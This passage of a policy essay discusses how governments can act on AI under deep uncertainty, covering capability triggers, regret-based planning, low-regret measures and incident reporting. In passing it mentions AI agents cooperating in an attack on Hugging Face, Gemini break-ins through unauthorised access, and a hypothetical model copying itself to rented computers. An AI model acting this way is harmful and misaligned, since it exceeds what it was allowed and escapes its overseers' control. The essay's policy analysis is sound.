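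A proxy written into law, such as training compute, can stop predicting what lawmakers care about, because developers can change their methods faster than legislators can amend the law. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that the alternatives to compute are available later, since test results exist only after training and user numbers only after release. They still advise against using compute alone, and want regulators to be able to change both the threshold and the measure it is based on. Regulators could check each year whether the models above the threshold are still the ones that testers find dangerous, and replace the measure if they are not.

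Bommasani and colleagues also caution against general measures of a developer's size, since a small company like DeepSeek can build an influential model. Three months later, California used such a measure, annual revenue, in SB 53.

### Whether people expect too much or too little

Two of the eight errors make AI look too strong, two make it look too weak, and four can do either, so the list does not show which way people usually err. That seems to depend on who is judging and what they are judging.

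Since 2022, experts who made numerical forecasts have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. Experts have a worse record on distant goals, about which they have often been too optimistic, as Léon Dostert was about machine translation. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when AI would reach human level, which found no clear difference between experts' forecasts, non-experts' forecasts and forecasts that had already failed.

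Officials have made both kinds of error, and they have often made the one that supported a policy they already wanted. DARPA's managers did this with the Japanese threat, and David Sacks did it with GPT-5. An official can guard against this by asking which result would count against the policy.

There is too little evidence to say in which direction markets tend to err. Investors' error over R1 was more about demand for chips than about what AI could do. Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as a robust sign of what the industry believes about near-term progress, but warn that investors can create bubbles. Their rating reflects how consistent the signal is, not how accurate it has been.

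### Hindsight and memorable cases

These cases can show how errors happen but not how often they happen, because people remember cases in which someone reacted strongly or turned out to be wrong. If officials assessed 100 new models and misjudged ten, and historians wrote only about those ten, every recorded case would contain an error even though the officials were right 90% of the time.

Overreactions are also easier to find than failures to react, because they leave behind a programme, a ban or a fall in share prices. But their costs are harder to see. Sarma and colleagues point out that people notice when a government has failed to prepare for a disaster, but nobody can count the research that strict rules discouraged.

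Hindsight makes sensible precautions look foolish. An adviser who recommends a modest precaution against a 10% danger will seem alarmist nine times out of ten, even if the advice is right every time. When a precaution works, the result looks just like a false alarm, so the lack of a catastrophe after Mythos could mean either that precautions worked or that the alarm was false.

Judging a decision by what people knew when they made it is fairer, but it requires a record from the time. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a policy framework, ends with a formal record of how policymakers applied their decision rules and who dissented. Britain's Science Research Council did part of this in 1973 when it published Lighthill's survey with replies. Readers can therefore see that Donald Michie's main objection was available at the time and didn't depend on knowing about later neural networks.

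### Where the cases differ

The same error can cost far more in one case than in another, depending largely on who has the evidence, how quickly they decide, and whether they can undo the decision:

| Case | Who held the main evidence | Time to the decision | Whether people could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALPAC on machine translation | Anyone who could read the output | About two years | Slowly, because research groups break up |
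| Lighthill report | Researchers, mostly in published work | Months | Slowly; the loss of confidence lasted almost a decade |
| DeepSeek R1 | The public | A week for markets, weeks for device bans | Yes |
| Fable 5 shutdown | Anthropic, Amazon and the government | One day after Amazon's call | Yes, and the government did so after 18 days |
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | About ten weeks to the White House Accord | The Accord, yes; the break-in, no |
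| Encryption warnings | OpenAI, Anthropic and federal agencies | Unknown, because the discovery dates are secret | Nobody can recall a published method of attack |

Evidence of AI capability that was once public is now private. ALPAC could rely on tests of ordinary readers, but in December 2026 outsiders could not learn which encryption was affected. People can still misread public evidence, as investors did with DeepSeek.

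Slow decisions were not always safer. The Commerce Department shut down Fable 5 in a day on weak evidence, but could restore it within weeks. Lighthill took two months over his survey, and the resulting loss of confidence in British AI was much harder to repair. Governments should want stronger evidence for a decision that is hard to undo, even when it is less urgent.

### Triggers tied to demonstrated capability

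A government can plan to act when AI does a particular thing rather than in the year forecasters expect it. Sarma and colleagues match the trigger to the type of policy. Security measures should respond to demonstrated capability, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, but governments need years to set up the retraining and insurance schemes. Research funding should continue regardless of the forecasts.

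Suppose Britain had planned to warn the owners of critical networks once any model finished all 32 steps of UK AISI's simulated attack. Mythos would have triggered the warning in April 2026, and nobody would have needed to settle whether it was one month or seven months ahead of trend. But open-weight models trailed the leading models by only about four to seven months on cyber tasks, so an owner who needed a year to repair a network would have been warned too late.

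A lower trigger gives more warning. If defenders need N months, open-weight models are L months behind, and the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every d months, the trigger should be below the dangerous level by a factor of

2^((N − L)/d).

With N at 12, L at 4 and d at 4.7, the factor is about 3.3. If the danger begins when models can complete 20-hour tasks, the government should act when they can complete tasks of about 6 hours. Lower triggers produce more false alarms, and they can still be late if progress speeds up or testers fail to bring out what a model can do.

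Sarma and colleagues warn against making the response automatic. AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks, but no single milestone has changed policy much, partly because people dispute what each one means. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. A trigger is probably more useful if it makes named officials meet within days and lets them choose the response, using legal powers they already have.

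### Monitor-and-adapt planning

*Deep uncertainty* means that the people involved in a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works or what numbers to use in modeling it. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses a similar definition for climate policy, and it fits AI well.

Governments usually predict and then act, ranking dangers by likelihood and harm and preparing for those at the top. Mengesha and colleagues cite Britain's pandemic plans as a warning. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19. Britain's security risk assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those judged less likely than once in 100,000 years.

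Under *monitor-and-adapt* planning, officials look for measures that work tolerably well in many possible futures and agree on signs that would make them revise the plan. Defence planners and Dutch flood engineers already work this way. The invented figures below show how planners can choose without assigning probabilities:

| Plan | Loss if progress slows | Loss if the trend continues | Loss if there is a jump | Largest regret |
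|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 6 | 20 | 15 |
| Build a small team that can expand | 2 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Impose strict limits now | 10 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

*Regret* is how much more a plan loses than the best plan would have lost in the same future. If there is a jump, waiting loses 20 and strict limits lose 5, so the regret from waiting is 15. The small team's regret is never more than 3, so a cautious planner would choose the small team. But an official who was 95% sure that progress would slow would expect to lose less by waiting. Someone also still has to estimate the losses.

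Mengesha and colleagues apply this approach to AI by asking what a government must be able to do. They consider four threats: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each, they vary three conditions, such as whether someone intended the harm, to get eight scenarios. They then rate whether each ability would help in a scenario, whether officials could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it.

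One of their examples is an unreleased model that copies itself to rented computers. Officials don't need to estimate how likely this is to ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power it would have to stop the model. Similar questions would have been useful before the attack on Hugging Face. Planners could have asked who would trace an attack by an AI agent, or who could examine a developer's records without an invitation, even if they did not foresee 700 agents cooperating.

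The method needs more testing. In their pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of 65 government abilities, at most twice each, and did the rating themselves. The scenarios are also easy to bias. In an earlier American exercise, 12 of 15 scenarios concerned terrorism, and the resulting list of abilities suited terrorism best. A government that has agreed to adapt may still be too slow, especially if it needs new legislation.

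### Low-regret measures

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, were unsure whether the benefits of pacing would exceed its costs. They looked for measures that would be worth taking anyway. Such a measure should:

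1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse.

The Fable 5 shutdown fails all five. The government published no evidence of serious, irreversible harm, and it cut off every user of a model that was already public. It alarmed allies over a bypass that may have added nothing to what attackers could do. It penalised a developer with strong safeguards even though rival models could do the same task, and it acted through an unpublished letter with no clear route of appeal. The clearinghouse for software flaws, which President Trump had ordered ten days earlier,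 does much better because repairing software is useful whether or not AI attacks increase.

Fist and colleagues propose 23 measures, including at least $84 million a year for CAISI and research into ways of verifying how data centres use their computers. Some of the others are less obviously low-regret, such as tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead. The evidence from DeepSeek does not settle how well such controls work, and they burden American companies and allies, which someone who doubts the controls would regret.

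A government can also adopt many low-regret measures without facing the hard choice of whether to order people to stop using a dangerous model. Any such order would slow the spread of AI and be expensive if the danger proved unreal, so it would struggle to meet the second and third criteria. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues gives a small illustration. The ability to mobilise institutions ranked near the top under a "no-regret" rule, which counts the scenarios where an ability helps without backfiring badly. Under a rule that counted only abilities decisive enough to stop the crisis, it qualified in 4% of scenarios, while the ability to contain a deployed model came first with 32%.

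Fist and colleagues suggest defining which kinds of automated research are dangerous and encouraging companies that cross a threshold to move staff and computing power to safety work or to new uses of AI. They leave open where the thresholds should be and whether the government should influence where the resources go. They argue that preparing in the meantime makes politicians under pressure less likely to resort to something crude, such as banning new data centres.

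### Measures that produce evidence

When officials lack evidence, they can pass rules that help produce it. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report the governor of California requested, recommend that developers publish more about their safety practices and that outside researchers be free to test models without being banned or sued. They also recommend protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events. They cite a 2024 index in which major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society.

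A reporting system has to define which events count, what information to give, who must report, and to whom. Bommasani and colleagues would start with a narrow list of harms, so that important reports do not get lost among trivial ones, and widen it later. They would require developers to report and make reporting voluntary for users. Confidentiality can help, as it does in NASA's aviation safety reporting system.

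The Gemini break-ins show what such a rule might add. Google knew about them from late July 2026 but kept quiet until September. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, describe the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced that July, which would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Under that rule, the government would have known about the break-ins by early August if they had qualified. By Google's account, Gemini did no damage, so a definition based on damage might have missed the break-ins, but one based on unauthorised access would have covered them.

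A reporting deadline does not help if the company has not noticed the event, as happened at Anthropic, so a duty to report has to come with a duty to monitor. Bommasani and colleagues write that people often fail to report bad reactions to vaccines even when the law requires it. They also cite an estimate that reviewing mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost a US agency billions of dollars over ten years.

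Because of underreporting, these systems are better at revealing new kinds of failure than at measuring how common failures are. If reports double in a year, incidents may have doubled, or companies may have become twice as likely to report them. Collecting information can also become a substitute for action. Bommasani and colleagues mention that critics call this "transparency washing", and reply that governments should plan in advance how they will use what they learn.

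### The case against waiting for a wake-up call

Some advocates accept that their proposals are politically impossible today but expect a shocking event to change that. Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that this is a poor strategy. Developers' safeguards may prevent small harms without stopping a determined group, so the first clear sign of danger could be a disaster. Near misses rarely make national headlines. Job losses may build up too gradually to produce a single shock. Investigators may take so long to discover AI's role in a cyberattack that politicians have already moved on.

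A shock can also lead to the wrong response. Leicht compares this to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German forces went around in 1940. The French had noticed the threat but prepared for the previous war. He thinks the first shock matters most, because afterwards people have taken positions and legislators have bills ready. He gives DeepSeek R1, which he considers a fairly marginal technical advance, as an example of attention going to the wrong event.

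The Hugging Face attack partly contradicts him. Although it did limited damage, people knew from the first announcement that an AI agent was responsible, and it contributed to the White House Accord. But the Accord was voluntary, which supports his view that a shock does not by itself produce strong policy. The organisations' failure to notice Anthropic's models supports his worry about missed warnings.

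A capability trigger differs from a wake-up call because officials choose it in advance and a test can set it off before anyone is harmed. Relying on a trigger amounts to waiting for a wake-up call if officials set it so high that only a disaster would reach it, or if they prepare no response.

In a later essay, *Seductive Salience*, Leicht warns that once AI becomes a major political issue, policy will depend more on the public mood than on the merits of each proposal. He wants experts and politicians to settle measures that require precision, such as safety rules for the most capable models, while few people are paying attention. He admits that this delays the public's say. That is a serious objection when the experts include companies with a lot to gain. Publishing draft measures early, with the evidence behind them, would partly answer the objection, though it might also attract the attention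 he wants to avoid.
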